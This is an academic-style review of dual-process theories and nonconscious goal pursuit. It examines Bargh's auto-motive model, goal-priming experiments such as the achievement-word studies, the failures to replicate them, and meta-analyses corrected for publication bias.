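Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that hardly any other supporters of dual-process theories had given up the longer list. They also quoted their critics' work. Evans and Stanovich had written in 2013 that autonomous processes "have other correlated features", such as speed. In a 2017 paper, De Neys and a co-author had described Type 1 processing as fast and unconscious, and Type 2 as slow, conscious and controlled. Melnikoff and Bargh added that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else can't predict anything, so an account built on it would not be a theory.

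The quotations are damaging because, even if the definitions don't mention speed or awareness, researchers who expect these to accompany autonomy need evidence that they do. The definition of autonomy also already combines two features, efficiency and a lack of control. In the passage that Melnikoff and Bargh quote, Evans and Stanovich explain autonomy by saying that Type 1 processes demand little working memory and are "mandatory" once triggered.

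The argument about predictions is weaker. A defining feature could predict something else even if it didn't correlate with the features on the traditional list. Stanovich's research, for example, links decoupling to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Melnikoff and Bargh also go too far when they write that there are good reasons to think the four features are "completely uncorrelated". Their examples show that a process can have some of the features without the others, which can happen whether the features are uncorrelated or very strongly correlated.

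### The same answer by either route

De Neys later criticised a different assumption of dual-process theories in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). He calls it exclusivity, the idea that some answers are available only through deliberation. Suppose a person can win a prize by drawing a red marble, either from a tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or from one with 9 out of 100. The smaller tray gives a better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the larger one because it has more red marbles. The traditional explanation is that people can find the better tray only by deliberating.

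De Neys finds no solid evidence for exclusivity in research on logical, moral and cooperative choices. As with the bat-and-ball problem, people who solve logical problems correctly often have the right answer from the start. A 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand found that limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average, although some theorists thought that people are intuitively generous and become selfish when they deliberate.

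A person's answer is an unreliable guide to how automatic their thinking was, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways, one by remembering it and the other by working it out.

De Neys reports one sign that some features go together. Bago and De Neys asked people to justify their answers to logical problems, both after a quick first response and after they had time to think. People with the right answer could usually justify it after thinking, but often struggled to after the first response. People thus seem to become more aware of the reasons for an answer as they deliberate. However, they may just have needed more time to put their reasons into words, and a good justification need not describe how they found the answer.

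He also has to explain how people start deliberating. If the deliberate system decides when to switch itself on, it must already be running. De Neys proposes that competing intuitions create uncertainty, and that people deliberate when it passes a threshold. If the intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where U is the uncertainty. Suppose "10 cents" has a strength of .9 and "5 cents" a strength of .2. The uncertainty is only .3, so the person may just answer "10 cents". With strengths of .7 and .6, it is .9, and she is more likely to stop and think. De Neys admits that this is probably too simple, because two very weak intuitions of equal strength produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones.

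In this model, monitoring the intuitions takes no effort, but people consciously feel the uncertainty it produces. If he is right, deliberate thinking starts with a process that has features from both lists.

Some of the 34 commentaries published with De Neys's article strongly defended the dual-process framework. The defenders included Richard Shiffrin, Walter Schneider and Gordon Logan, whose experiments and theories shaped the study of practised skills. Melnikoff and Bargh recommended abandoning the framework. Sherman and Klein (2023) concluded in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* that researchers must test how far processes have the features of either system. In his response, De Neys agreed with Melnikoff and Bargh that there is no empirical evidence that the two kinds of thinking differ in kind and not just in degree. He still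 finds the framework useful for organising research and thinks this question doesn't matter much.

### How a process works and when it runs

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up how a process turns an input into an output with the circumstances in which it runs. Some social psychologists call the first its operating principles and the second its operating conditions. A child who counts to work out 4 + 3 and a child who remembers that the answer is 7 use different operating principles. Whether either child can answer while memorising a list of words is a question about operating conditions.

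All four automaticity features describe the conditions under which a process runs, not how it works. For example, if people can compare a hidden number with 5, they may use the same method as for a visible number or a different one. Showing that they were unaware of the number doesn't establish which method they used.

A theory can still predict that a certain operating principle goes with certain conditions. For example, Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg's 1990 theory of first impressions predicts that putting a stranger into a category, such as "student", takes little attention and that combining individual details about him takes more. Researchers can test this by giving people a demanding second task and checking which kind of impression it disrupts.

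The same distinction is a problem for defining Type 1 thinking by autonomy and Type 2 by decoupling. Autonomy is an operating condition and decoupling is an operating principle, so one process could have both. For example, a worried father may keep picturing his daughter in a car crash, although he didn't choose to imagine it and can't make himself stop. He also knows that no crash has happened, so he is keeping the imagined event separate from his beliefs. His thoughts seem to fit both definitions. A defender of the definitions could reply that only the first image is autonomous and that the father needs working memory to sustain it, but that claim would have to be tested.

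### Measuring the clustering

To find out whether the features cluster, researchers would need to measure all four in a large and varied set of processes. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations. If each feature were present in half of all processes and the features were independent, the two pure combinations, with all four features or none, would together account for 12.5% of processes. The strict package view predicts 100%, and the looser view predicts close to that. A result of 40% would mean that the features cluster somewhat but most processes are mixed.

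The features might also form smaller groups. For instance, unintentional processes might usually be hard to control, while awareness varies separately. Researchers would therefore need the correlation between each pair of features as well as the number of pure cases. Most of the features come in degrees, so it would be better to measure, for example, how much attention a process needs than to classify it as efficient or inefficient.

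Choosing the processes would be difficult because nobody has a complete list to draw a fair sample from. Typing could count as one process or several, including reading the page, choosing the next word and moving each finger. Researchers would also have to use stimuli of similar strength and familiarity, since both can reduce the need for attention.

Errors of measurement can hide a real correlation. The standard formula is

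observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between awareness and efficiency is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is only 0.3. Using one task to measure two features can instead inflate the correlation. For example, the Stroop task involves both intention and control, so anything that changes the size of the interference could make the two scores rise or fall together.

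In their 2023 commentary, Melnikoff and Bargh wrote that nobody had tried to show that speed, effort and intention correlate to any meaningful degree. They expected any attempt to fail because psychologists have documented so many mixed processes. But nobody knows what share of all processes are mixed, and even a correlation of 0.80 would leave many exceptions to document.

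## Which features nonconscious goal pursuit claims

Bargh, the psychologist most responsible for the claim that people pursue goals automatically, doubts that the features of automaticity go together, so by his own standards the claim could mean several things. He and his colleagues have consistently said that people can be unaware of a goal and can begin pursuing it without choosing to. They have been less consistent about whether the pursuit requires attention and whether people can control it.

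### From situation to goal to behaviour

Bargh proposed the auto-motive model in 1990. Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, a handbook chapter from 2005, explain that he extended to goals what psychologists already believed about stereotypes. Someone who repeatedly thinks of a group in a stereotyped way will eventually do so just on seeing a member of it. If people store goals in memory much as they store stereotypes, a familiar situation should be able to activate a goal in the same way. The model has three steps:

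1. A person often pursues the same goal in the same kind of situation. Because the situation and the goal are active in memory together, they become associated.
2. Later, the situation activates the goal without the person choosing it.
3. The goal then guides what the person thinks and does, just as it would if she had chosen it.

For example, a woman who always competed with her brother as a child may become competitive whenever he walks into the room, though she hasn't decided to compete and there may be nothing to win.

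The model's boldest claim is that an unchosen goal works just like a chosen one. A situation could bring a goal to mind without having much effect, as when a poster outside a gym reminds people to exercise but they don't. Gollwitzer and Bargh therefore distinguish showing that a goal can become active automatically from showing that it keeps operating outside awareness.

Most experiments on the model skip the first step by presenting words for the goal itself rather than a situation that people associate with it. A 2003 study by Fitzsimons and Bargh came closer to testing the full model. Some of its participants usually tried to make their mothers proud. After a subtle reminder of their mothers, these participants did better on tests of verbal ability than a control group. The reminder had no such effect on participants who had other goals with their mothers, such as helping them. Participants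 who wanted to make their mothers proud but got no reminder did no better than the control group either, so the result wasn't simply due to people with that goal having better verbal ability.

### The first goal-priming experiments

Chartrand and Bargh's 1996 study started from an older result. Hamilton, Katz and Leirer, in *Cognitive Representation of Personality Impressions* (1980), had people read descriptions of behaviour and told some to memorise them and others to form an impression. Those forming an impression remembered more.

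Chartrand and Bargh tested whether people could be prompted to form an impression without being told to. Participants first made sentences out of scrambled words. One group's words included some related to forming impressions, such as "judge" and "evaluate", while the other's included some related to memorising, such as "retain" and "absorb". Everyone then read descriptions of 16 things a person had done, expecting only to answer some questions, and took a surprise memory test. The group given the impression words recalled more of the behaviours and organised them more by theme, just as people had when told to form an impression.

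This task was well chosen because few participants would have guessed the result. Someone who noticed words like "retain" and wanted to please the experimenter would presumably have tried to remember more, but the group given those words remembered less.

In 2001 Bargh, Gollwitzer and three colleagues reported five more experiments. In the first, students who solved word puzzles containing achievement words such as "strive" and "succeed" did better on a later verbal task than students whose puzzles had no such words. (Harris, Coburn and colleagues later repeated two of the 2001 experiments and found no effect of the primes in their first attempt.) The second experiment used a negotiation task in which people could cooperate or compete. The researchers primed half the participants with cooperation, and told half of both the primed and unprimed participants outright to cooperate. Both the primes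 and the instruction increased cooperative moves.

### A goal or only an idea

A word like "strive" could improve performance without giving anyone a goal, if it merely brought the idea of achievement to mind and that idea influenced behaviour directly. The other three experiments in the 2001 paper tested for signs that psychologists had long associated with motivation.

One sign of an active goal is how its effects change over time. An idea usually fades from mind quickly after use, but according to a 1970 theory by John Atkinson and David Birch, an unmet goal stays active or grows stronger until the person reaches it or actively gives it up. After the achievement primes, participants began the next task either immediately or five minutes later. Some judged a story character who might or might not have been ambitious, and others made words from Scrabble tiles. Without a delay, the primes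 made people judge the character as more achievement-oriented and find more words. After five minutes, the effect on judgements had disappeared, while the effect on word-finding had grown.

The next experiment tested persistence. The experimenter said that she had to leave the room and would tell participants over an intercom when to stop looking for words. A hidden camera showed that over 50% of the primed participants kept looking after the signal to stop, compared with just over 20% of the others.

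In the last experiment, a staged power cut interrupted the word search halfway through. When the power came back five minutes later, participants learned they had time either to finish the search or to rate how funny some cartoons were. Earlier testing had shown that people greatly preferred the cartoons. Even so, 66% of the participants primed with achievement words went back to the word search, compared with 35% of the others.

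Persistence and resumption are weaker evidence of a goal than they seem, because persisting is part of the idea of achievement. Someone with "strive" on her mind might keep searching for that reason alone. Evidence that people primed to cooperate went back to an interrupted negotiation would have been stronger. The delay result doesn't have this problem, because a fading idea should have affected both tasks less after five minutes.

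Aarts, Custers and Marien (2008) separated ideas from goals more directly. They exposed people to words about exertion, such as "vigor", and for some people they paired those words with pleasant ones. When signaled to squeeze a handgrip, people exposed to the exertion words started earlier than people who weren't, but only those exposed to the pairings squeezed harder. Papies and Aarts review this work in the handbook chapter *Automatic self-regulation* and conclude that an outcome becomes a goal when people associate it with a positive feeling.

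Satisfying a goal should also weaken it, unlike an idea, which should stay active when used. In experiments by Kawada and colleagues, which Gollwitzer and Bargh describe, people with a goal to compete expected their future opponent in a game to be competitive too, whether the researchers had told them to compete or had primed them with hidden words. But if they first had a chance to compete at something else, they no longer projected the goal onto their opponent.

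In four studies, William Hart and Dolores Albarracín measured how much people generally cared about achievement and then exposed them to achievement words. After the words, people who cared a lot pursued achievement more, while those who cared little pursued fun instead. This is unusual evidence for goals. The idea of achievement alone shouldn't make anyone look for fun, but a goal might, if years of being urged to succeed had taught the less motivated people to want a break. A theory that lets a prime have opposite effects risks explaining any result, so it matters that they measured motivation separately.

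### What people don't notice

Most participants in these experiments saw the primes. They read the word "strive" and used it in a puzzle. The researchers claim that participants didn't know the words had affected them or that they were pursuing a goal.

Papies and Aarts use "automatic" only to mean that people regulate their behaviour "without conscious awareness of the triggers and of the processes guiding their behavior". They accept that other features of automaticity may apply, but leave them aside. This makes their claim much easier to test than a claim about automaticity in general.

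Even so, "awareness of the triggers" is ambiguous. In one field study that Papies and Aarts describe, shoppers entering a grocery store received either a flyer with words about dieting or a control flyer. Overweight shoppers who got the dieting flyer bought fewer unhealthy snacks, while shoppers of normal weight were unaffected. The shoppers had held the flyer, so at most they were unaware that it was a trigger. The effect didn't depend on how much they thought about the flyer, and Papies and Aarts infer that awareness was unnecessary. But a shopper could have forgotten the flyer and still have thought consciously about her diet while choosing snacks.

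The evidence that people are unaware of the goal itself comes mainly from what they say afterwards. In the 1996 experiment, very few participants reported having tried either to form an impression or to memorise, and the primes did not affect which of the two they reported. In a field experiment at an airport, Fitzsimons and Bargh asked travellers questions about a friend or a co-worker before asking them for help. Most travellers later refused to believe that the questions had influenced them. We would expect the same disbelief whether they were unaware of an influence or there had been none.

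Gollwitzer and Bargh considered the negotiation experiment their strongest evidence. Afterwards, participants rated how hard they had tried to cooperate. Higher ratings went with more cooperation among participants who had been told to cooperate, but the correlation was near zero among those who had only been primed.

This result could also reflect how closely people monitored their own behaviour. Telling people to cooperate gives them a reason to keep track of how well they are doing it, so they should rate themselves more accurately later. People who were not told to cooperate may not have kept track. A correlation near zero shows that the ratings didn't vary with behaviour across the group, but it doesn't show that nobody consciously meant to cooperate. It is still better evidence than a denial, because it doesn't depend on whether people are generally willing to admit to a goal.

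People may also become conscious of a primed goal without knowing where it came from. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) cites a proposal by Loersch and Payne that people mistake primed thoughts for their own. For example, someone reminded of money notices that she is thinking about it and concludes that she must want to stick to her budget. If primed goals work this way, people are unaware of the prime's influence but aware of the goal, so this wouldn't be nonconscious goal pursuit.

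A later essay, *The Unconscious Sources of Motivation and Goals* (Bargh and Gollwitzer, 2023), uses "unconscious" more loosely. It suggests asking people at a conference to name their most important goal for the trip. Most will mention giving a good talk or seeing colleagues, and nobody will say "to come home safely", though everyone agrees at once when they hear it. People may rarely think about this goal, but they can report it once someone mentions it, whereas the participants in the negotiation experiment supposedly couldn't report theirs even when asked directly. Examples like the journey home therefore make nonconscious goals seem more common than the experiments can show.

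### An unchosen goal in a chosen task

In the auto-motive model, no conscious choice activates the goal, so the start of goal pursuit is unintentional at least in the weaker sense. The goal then causes the behaviour, and Moors's definition of control doesn't require the goal to be conscious. By that definition, a student who finds more words because of a primed goal is controlling her search, even though she didn't control whether the goal became active.

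She also began the search on purpose, because the experimenter asked her to, but she didn't choose to try harder than she otherwise would have. The unintentional part of most goal-priming experiments is a similar change in how people do something they had already agreed to do. The intercom experiment goes further, since the primed participants kept working when they had been told to stop.

The situation alone doesn't determine which goals people take up. In a 2004 study by Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin, people read about someone whose behaviour implied a goal, such as making money, and then began to act on the same goal themselves. They did so more if they needed money, and they didn't adopt the goal if the other person pursued it in a socially unacceptable way. Because this process depends on what the person already wants, it doesn't fit well into Bargh's category of preconscious processes,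 which need only their stimulus.

People can also deliberately plan for a situation to start an action. Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention. It has the form "If I encounter situation X, I will do Y". For example, someone who wants to eat less meat might decide to ask for a vegetarian dish as soon as the waiter takes her order. Gollwitzer and Bargh argue that the waiter's arrival then triggers the request without a further decision. She chose the goal consciously, and the cue starts only the action. In the auto-motive model, the cue activates the goal itself, without a conscious decision. A report that a situation "automatically triggered goal-directed behaviour" could describe either case.

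### Whether a primed goal needs attention

In their 2005 chapter, Gollwitzer and Bargh called unconscious motivation efficient and therefore especially useful in busy social situations, where people have little attention to spare. In their 2023 essay, they wrote that unconscious goals can distract people from what they are doing and that these goals use up working memory, the limited capacity for keeping information in mind while using it.

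For the later claim they cite *Unconscious Goal Activation And The Hijacking Of The Executive Function* (Marien, Custers and colleagues, 2012), which investigates the idea that an unconsciously activated goal takes over executive control, the set of processes by which people keep their thoughts and actions on a task. Suppose someone is holding a phone number in mind when a chance remark activates her goal of impressing her boss. If the idea is right, she should be more likely to forget the number, and she won't know why. If the goal were efficient in the usual sense, she could pursue it and remember the number just as well as before.

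The two claims may be about different parts of the process. A situation that someone has often associated with a goal may well activate that goal with very little attention, while pursuing the goal takes as much attention as the activity requires. Bargh and Gollwitzer compare unconscious goals to the parts of driving, which need less attention after long practice. That comparison fits a woman who has played the same card game against her brother for twenty years, but not a student who has to make words from a set of tiles she has never seen. The student has often been in situations that called for achievement, but she has had no practice at this puzzle.

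It is also easy to confuse efficiency with effectiveness. Gollwitzer and Bargh say that unconscious goals are especially good at keeping people on task. A goal could do that by taking attention away from everything else, which would make it effective but very inefficient. The 2001 experiments measured how much better people performed, but they can't show how much attention the primed goals required, because none of them gave participants a demanding second task while the goal was active.

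### Running to completion and changing course

The claims about control seem to conflict. In 2001 Bargh and his colleagues described primed goals as running to completion once activated. In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh (2014) propose that an active goal changes how a person processes information and what she is likely to do, in ways that promote the goal's own end state even when this doesn't serve her overall interests. They explicitly include goals that guide behaviour without conscious awareness or control. They use "selfish" as a metaphor, saying only that goals influence people as if the goals cared about their own completion.

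Other work on primed goals emphasises flexibility. Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman (2009), *Automatic and flexible*, used a card-sorting test in which people must work out the correct rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. According to Wood and colleagues, people primed with achievement learned the new correct choices, while the others tended to persist with choices that had worked before. Eitam, Hassin and Schul (2008), *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, reported two experiments in which achievement primes helped people learn the structure of unfamiliar environments implicitly, that is, without setting out to learn it. Both findings count against the old assumption that unconscious goal pursuit can only repeat what someone has learned before.

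As with skilled movements, a flexible process may still be hard to stop. A man who can't stop worrying that he left the stove on may turn the car around, phone a neighbour or look for a camera app. The claim that a goal runs to completion is about whether its pursuit stops, while the card-sorting result is about how people pursue it, so both could be true of the same goal.

To find out whether primed goals are uncontrollable, researchers would have to give people a reason to resist them. The 2001 experiments didn't really do this. The participants who ignored the intercom had been told to stop, but that doesn't mean they wanted to stop and failed. They may have thought nobody was watching and a few more words would do no harm. In the experiment with the power cut, 34% of the primed participants chose the cartoons over the unfinished word search, and 35% of the unprimed ones finished the search.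 So the primes changed how likely people were to go back, but they didn't compel everyone.

In their 2023 essay, Bargh and Gollwitzer say that people can control even their unconscious motivations if they first become aware of them. If so, a primed goal is uncontrolled only while the person doesn't know about it, which doesn't make it uncontrollable. They also give an example of an unconscious motive overruling a conscious one. A host carrying a hot dish to the table badly wants not to drop it in front of the guests, but will drop it if the pain becomes too great. Letting go of a burning dish may be a reflex, however, and a reflex doesn't need any representation of a desired state. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the host could resist a primed goal to impress the guests.

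### Goals and habits

Familiar situations can also trigger habits, and a habit may look just like a nonconscious goal. A man who walks into his kitchen every morning and switches on the kettle might have an unconscious goal of drinking tea, or he might reach for the switch out of habit, without any such goal, because he is in the kitchen.

Wood and colleagues define a habit as a direct association in memory between a context and a response. In the auto-motive model, a situation activates a goal, which then selects the behaviour, whereas a habit needs no representation of the outcome between the context and the response. The predictions therefore differ when the outcome loses its value. A man pursuing the goal of having tea should leave the kettle alone once he learns that the tea has gone off, but if he is acting from habit, he may switch it on anyway.

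In the classic test, a 1985 experiment by Anthony Dickinson, rats that had been trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing it even when they no longer valued the food. Neal and colleagues ran a similar test in 2011 with people at a cinema. Those who habitually ate popcorn there ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. People with weaker habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale. When the researchers moved the experiment to a darkened meeting room and showed music videos, even the habitual popcorn-eaters ate more when it was fresh.

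Jan De Houwer suggested that the habitual eaters might have been pursuing another goal, because they valued eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues replied that people who valued the stale popcorn would presumably have said they liked it more. This isn't quite convincing, because someone can enjoy a ritual without enjoying the taste. The meeting room comparison doesn't settle the question either, because people there had no cinema ritual to complete.

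An experiment by Lin and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They trained hungry people to choose carrots whenever an abstract image appeared, then let them choose between carrots and M&Ms. People with a lot of training were more likely to choose carrots when the image was on the screen than when it wasn't. People with little training tended to choose the M&Ms with or without the image. The image had no obvious connection with health or hunger, so it is hard to see what goal it could have activated.

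Wood and colleagues also review a study of runners that offers the sharpest comparison with the auto-motive model. Frequent runners recognised words like "jogging" faster after hidden words for the places where they usually ran. Hidden words for their reasons for running did not speed up recognition in frequent runners, but did in occasional runners. The model predicts that frequent runners should have the strongest links between place, goal and running, because they have repeated the sequence most often. Instead, the goal seems to have dropped out of the sequence with practice. One could object that people may think of running without going for a run, so the study is evidence about the association and not the behaviour.

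Some researchers dispute that habits work without goals. *Associations do not energize behavior* defends Lewin's view that people act from habit only when they have a suitable goal. It cites experiments by Aarts and Dijksterhuis in which thoughts of a destination, such as a lecture, brought cycling to mind only for people who usually cycled there. Papies and Aarts likewise define habits as goal-directed behaviours that a context can trigger. Wood and colleagues reply that this view can't be refuted in practice, because whenever researchers rule out one goal, someone can suggest another. *Associations do not energize behavior* somewhat strengthens this complaint by saying that there can be no definite evidence for associations that Lewin's theory couldn't explain.

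The disagreement is partly about the word "habit", but changing an outcome's value is a useful test whatever one calls the result. Primed goals have passed versions of it. The dieting flyer affected only shoppers who were likely to value dieting, and the exertion words made people squeeze harder only when the words had been paired with something pleasant. The competition experiment comes closest to what Dickinson did with his rats, because it reduced the value of competing after people had the goal. A closer parallel would prime students with achievement and then tell them, before they start on the Scrabble tiles, that a computer fault means nobody will ever see their scores. If the primed students still find more words than the others, the words "strive" and "succeed" may have triggered only a habit of working hard.

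## How well goal-priming experiments support the claim

Experiments on nonconscious goals have to show that priming a goal changes what people do, and that it does so without their awareness. The second claim matters only if the first is true, and most of the dispute so far has been about the first.

### The favourable meta-analyses

Defenders of goal priming rely mainly on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The usual measure of the effect is

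d = (average of primed group − average of control group) / standard deviation

If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.35 means that the average primed person scores higher than about 64% of the control group.

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, collected 352 effects from 133 studies in which people came across words directly linked to a behaviour or goal, such as "win". The average effect size (d) was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, also included pictures and ideas that don't point to a particular behaviour, such as money or God. Their 862 effects averaged 0.37, and the subset from primes closely linked to a behaviour or goal averaged 0.34. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, included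 only achievement primes and outcomes relevant to work. Their 43 effects averaged 0.44.

The three averages agree partly because they share data. Dai and colleagues, for example, started from Weingarten's collection.

The studies were also small, and Weingarten and colleagues found that the typical experiment had about 24 people per group. If the true effect size is 0.33, an experiment with that many people has only a 20% chance of producing a significant result. An 80% chance would require 143 people per group.

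### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the first of the 2001 achievement-priming experiments by Bargh and his colleagues. Students solved a first puzzle, which primed some of them, then searched three more for 30 hidden words. Each student drew a folded, taped puzzle from a box so that the experimenter couldn't know who was in which group. The 48 primed students found 17.8 words on average and the other 50 found 19.4, the opposite of the predicted effect, though the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the researchers added the five-minute delay that had strengthened the effect in 2001, and again found no effect. Bargh no longer had most of the original materials, so the puzzles were not identical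 to those used in 2001.

Eitam, Hassin and Schul claimed in 2008 that achievement primes help people learn the structure of unfamiliar environments. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) reports that a large, later replication of their study failed. The replication was preregistered, so the researchers had recorded their plan before collecting data. The failure weakens the evidence that primed goals are flexible.

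*Many Labs 5* repeated an experiment on general goals of action and inaction. In the original, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues primed 98 people and then let only some of them satisfy the goal. Doodling, for instance, could satisfy an action goal. People with an unsatisfied action goal later produced more thoughts than unprimed people, and those with an unsatisfied inaction goal produced fewer. The new study had 1,690 participants at seven American colleges and universities and presented the primes in two ways. Neither version reproduced the original pattern, which an earlier German study had also failed to find. This weakens the evidence that primes activate goals and not just ideas.

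*Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)* (Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a story that arouses a desire for status leads people to choose environmentally friendly products. Twenty-four student groups in six countries tested 3,774 people and found no effect on their hypothetical choices. But only one site checked whether the story had aroused the desire, and the effect there was 0.32, compared with 3.69 in the original study. The story may therefore have failed to activate the goal, in which case the result would be little evidence about what an active goal does.

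### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, gathered 70 close replications of 49 findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The effect was smaller than the original in 66 of the 70 replications.

The results depended heavily on whether the replication team included an author of the original study. Eighteen teams did. Twelve of these found a significant effect in the original direction, and the average d was 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average d was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03). Only one of the 12 successes was preregistered.

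Original authors may know how to make a delicate procedure work. They may also have more reason to want a successful result, and more freedom to find one if they haven't preregistered their analysis. Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt the explanation based on skill because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the necessary skill would have to be very rare.

Low statistical power can't explain the result either. Weingarten and colleagues had warned that, with a power of 0.2, four out of five replications should fail even if priming works. But then about 10 of the 52 should have succeeded, and the chance of no successes would be

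0.8⁵² ≈ 0.000009

or about 1 in 110,000. If none of the effects exists, each replication still has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the chance of no successes is 0.975⁵², or about 27%.

The review covers social priming in general, including primes such as old age that name no goal, and gives no separate average for goals. The overall average could therefore hide an effect limited to goals, but only if few of the studies primed goals. Suppose 10 of the 52 studies did, their true effect was 0.35, and no other prime had any effect. If every study counted equally, the average would be 10 × 0.35 / 52, or about 0.07, which is well above the confidence interval. With only two such studies, it would be about 0.01, which is too small to notice.

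### How much publication bias could explain

If researchers run many small studies and publish mainly the successful ones, a meta-analysis can find a substantial effect where there is little or none. Weingarten and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 in published studies and 0.10 in unpublished ones. Dai and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 0.39 in published studies and 0.26 in unpublished ones, and tried several corrections for bias. The "behavioural" column covers primes closely linked to a behaviour or goal.

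| Assumption | All primes | Behavioural primes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Severe bias towards significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Significant results 10,000 times likelier to be published | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Small studies exaggerate the effect (PET) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The last method, PET, fits a line relating each effect to its standard error, then estimates what a study with no sampling error would find. For all primes the line is roughly

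expected d = 0.15 + 0.99 × standard error

A study with 24 people per group has a standard error of about 0.29, so its expected d is 0.44. With 500 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.06 and the expected d to 0.21. The corrected estimate for behavioural primes is 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.27, so it is compatible with no effect. Dai and colleagues warn that PET can overcorrect when studies differ as widely as these do. A related method, PEESE, gave an estimate of 0.29 for all primes.

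They conclude that priming is real and robust. They set aside the estimate of 0.03 because their collection includes effects in both directions, which they think makes a bias towards any significant result the better assumption. A bias towards predicted results seems more realistic, because a researcher who primes people with achievement and finds that they do worse may have trouble publishing that result. Nobody knows whether this bias was severe, but with another of their methods the effect remained significant even when they assumed it was.

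The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack rejects their conclusion in *Priming*, a 2026 blog post on Replication Index. He argues that combining selectively reported studies can't remove the selection, and that a robust effect should appear reliably in new experiments. He quotes the paper's figures correctly but uses them unevenly. He calls the difference between preregistered studies, which averaged 0.02, and the others, which averaged 0.37, "fatal" to a simple claim of robustness. The 0.02 comes from only 13 effects in three reports, and its confidence interval of −0.20 to 0.24 is hard to reconcile with 0.37 but still allows for a small effect. He also leaves out the estimates of 0.03 and 0.10, which would have helped his case.

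Schimmack's point about new experiments is stronger. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average effect, while a prediction interval shows how large the true effect might be in the next study. Dai and colleagues report only the first, but their estimates of how much the effects vary (variances of 0.13 and 0.03) allow a rough calculation of the second:

0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.13 + 0.03) ≈ −0.42 to 1.15

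On these figures, the effect in a new priming study could be large and positive, zero, or moderately negative. The average of 0.37 is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular prime will work.

Dai and colleagues reply that replicators also make choices that can produce a misleading result, and that failed replications may now be easier to publish than successful ones. Both are possible, but a publication bias towards failures would not explain why original authors so often succeed.

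### Primed goals at work

Latham and colleagues report their largest effects outside the laboratory, where eleven effects averaged 0.67, compared with 0.44 in the laboratory. In one field study they build on, employees of a fund-raising call centre raised nearly 30% more money when given a photograph of a woman winning a race.

Shanks and Vadillo analysed 13 field effects they had selected, from 683 people, and found low power and suggestive signs of publication bias. They also compared primed goals with openly stated ones. In a meta-analysis of 384 effects, explicit goal setting had an effect size of 0.34. This was about half of what Latham's group had reported for primed goals in the field, and it would be surprising if priming a goal with a photograph worked twice as well as stating it openly.

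In reply, Latham and colleagues point out that an outside researcher found negligible bias in their overall data, and that Shanks and Vadillo reproduced their overall result. They admit that many of the samples are small and that they found only one unpublished experiment. They write that the possibility of publication bias is "self-evident" with so few field studies.

In Replication Index's *Gary Latham*, Schimmack divides the same data by laboratory. Studies by Latham and his collaborators succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 24% for studies by everyone else. Mac Giolla and colleagues found the same pattern. Schimmack also pooled four experiments in which Latham and a colleague used a picture without giving people feedback on their performance. The average effect was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.36. The picture may work better with feedback, but feedback could make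 people think consciously about how well they are doing.

### The appeal to context

Many defenders of priming say it depends on circumstances that a replication can easily change. Weingarten and colleagues suggest that one such circumstance is how much people value the goal. In their data, the effect size was 0.64 when researchers had raised the goal's value or chosen people who cared about it, 0.32 when they had done neither, and about zero when the value was low. Participants in the failed replications may not have valued the goal enough for priming to work.

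This is a better defence than an appeal to unknown differences, because researchers can test it by measuring how much participants care. But the evidence for it is mixed. For behavioural primes, Dai and colleagues found almost the same effect when the goal's value was high (0.40) as when nobody had changed it (0.38). The effect reversed when the value was low, but only eight of their 862 effects came from low-value conditions of any kind. It also seems unlikely that the students in Harris's experiments cared too little about achievement for the primes to work.

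Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that context can matter, but it could explain their result only if all 52 independent replications had changed something essential. They ask the original researchers to say in advance when an effect should appear, since otherwise no failed replication could count against it. They also concede that sceptics may have chosen the 35 independently tested findings because they looked fragile. Other primes might replicate better, but independent researchers would have to show this.

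### Whether people were unaware

Even if the average effect is real, most of the studies can't show that it is nonconscious. About 84% of the effects that Dai and colleagues collected came from visible primes, and only 38% came from studies with funnelled debriefing. For the rest, Dai and colleagues admit that it was hard to tell whether participants had guessed the hypothesis, but they think this is unlikely because priming is subtle. As Schimmack objects, that assumes what the studies need to show.

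Weingarten and colleagues report that 76% of the studies they analyzed had an explicit awareness check. That figure is more reassuring, but they counted any explicit check, including a single question at the end.

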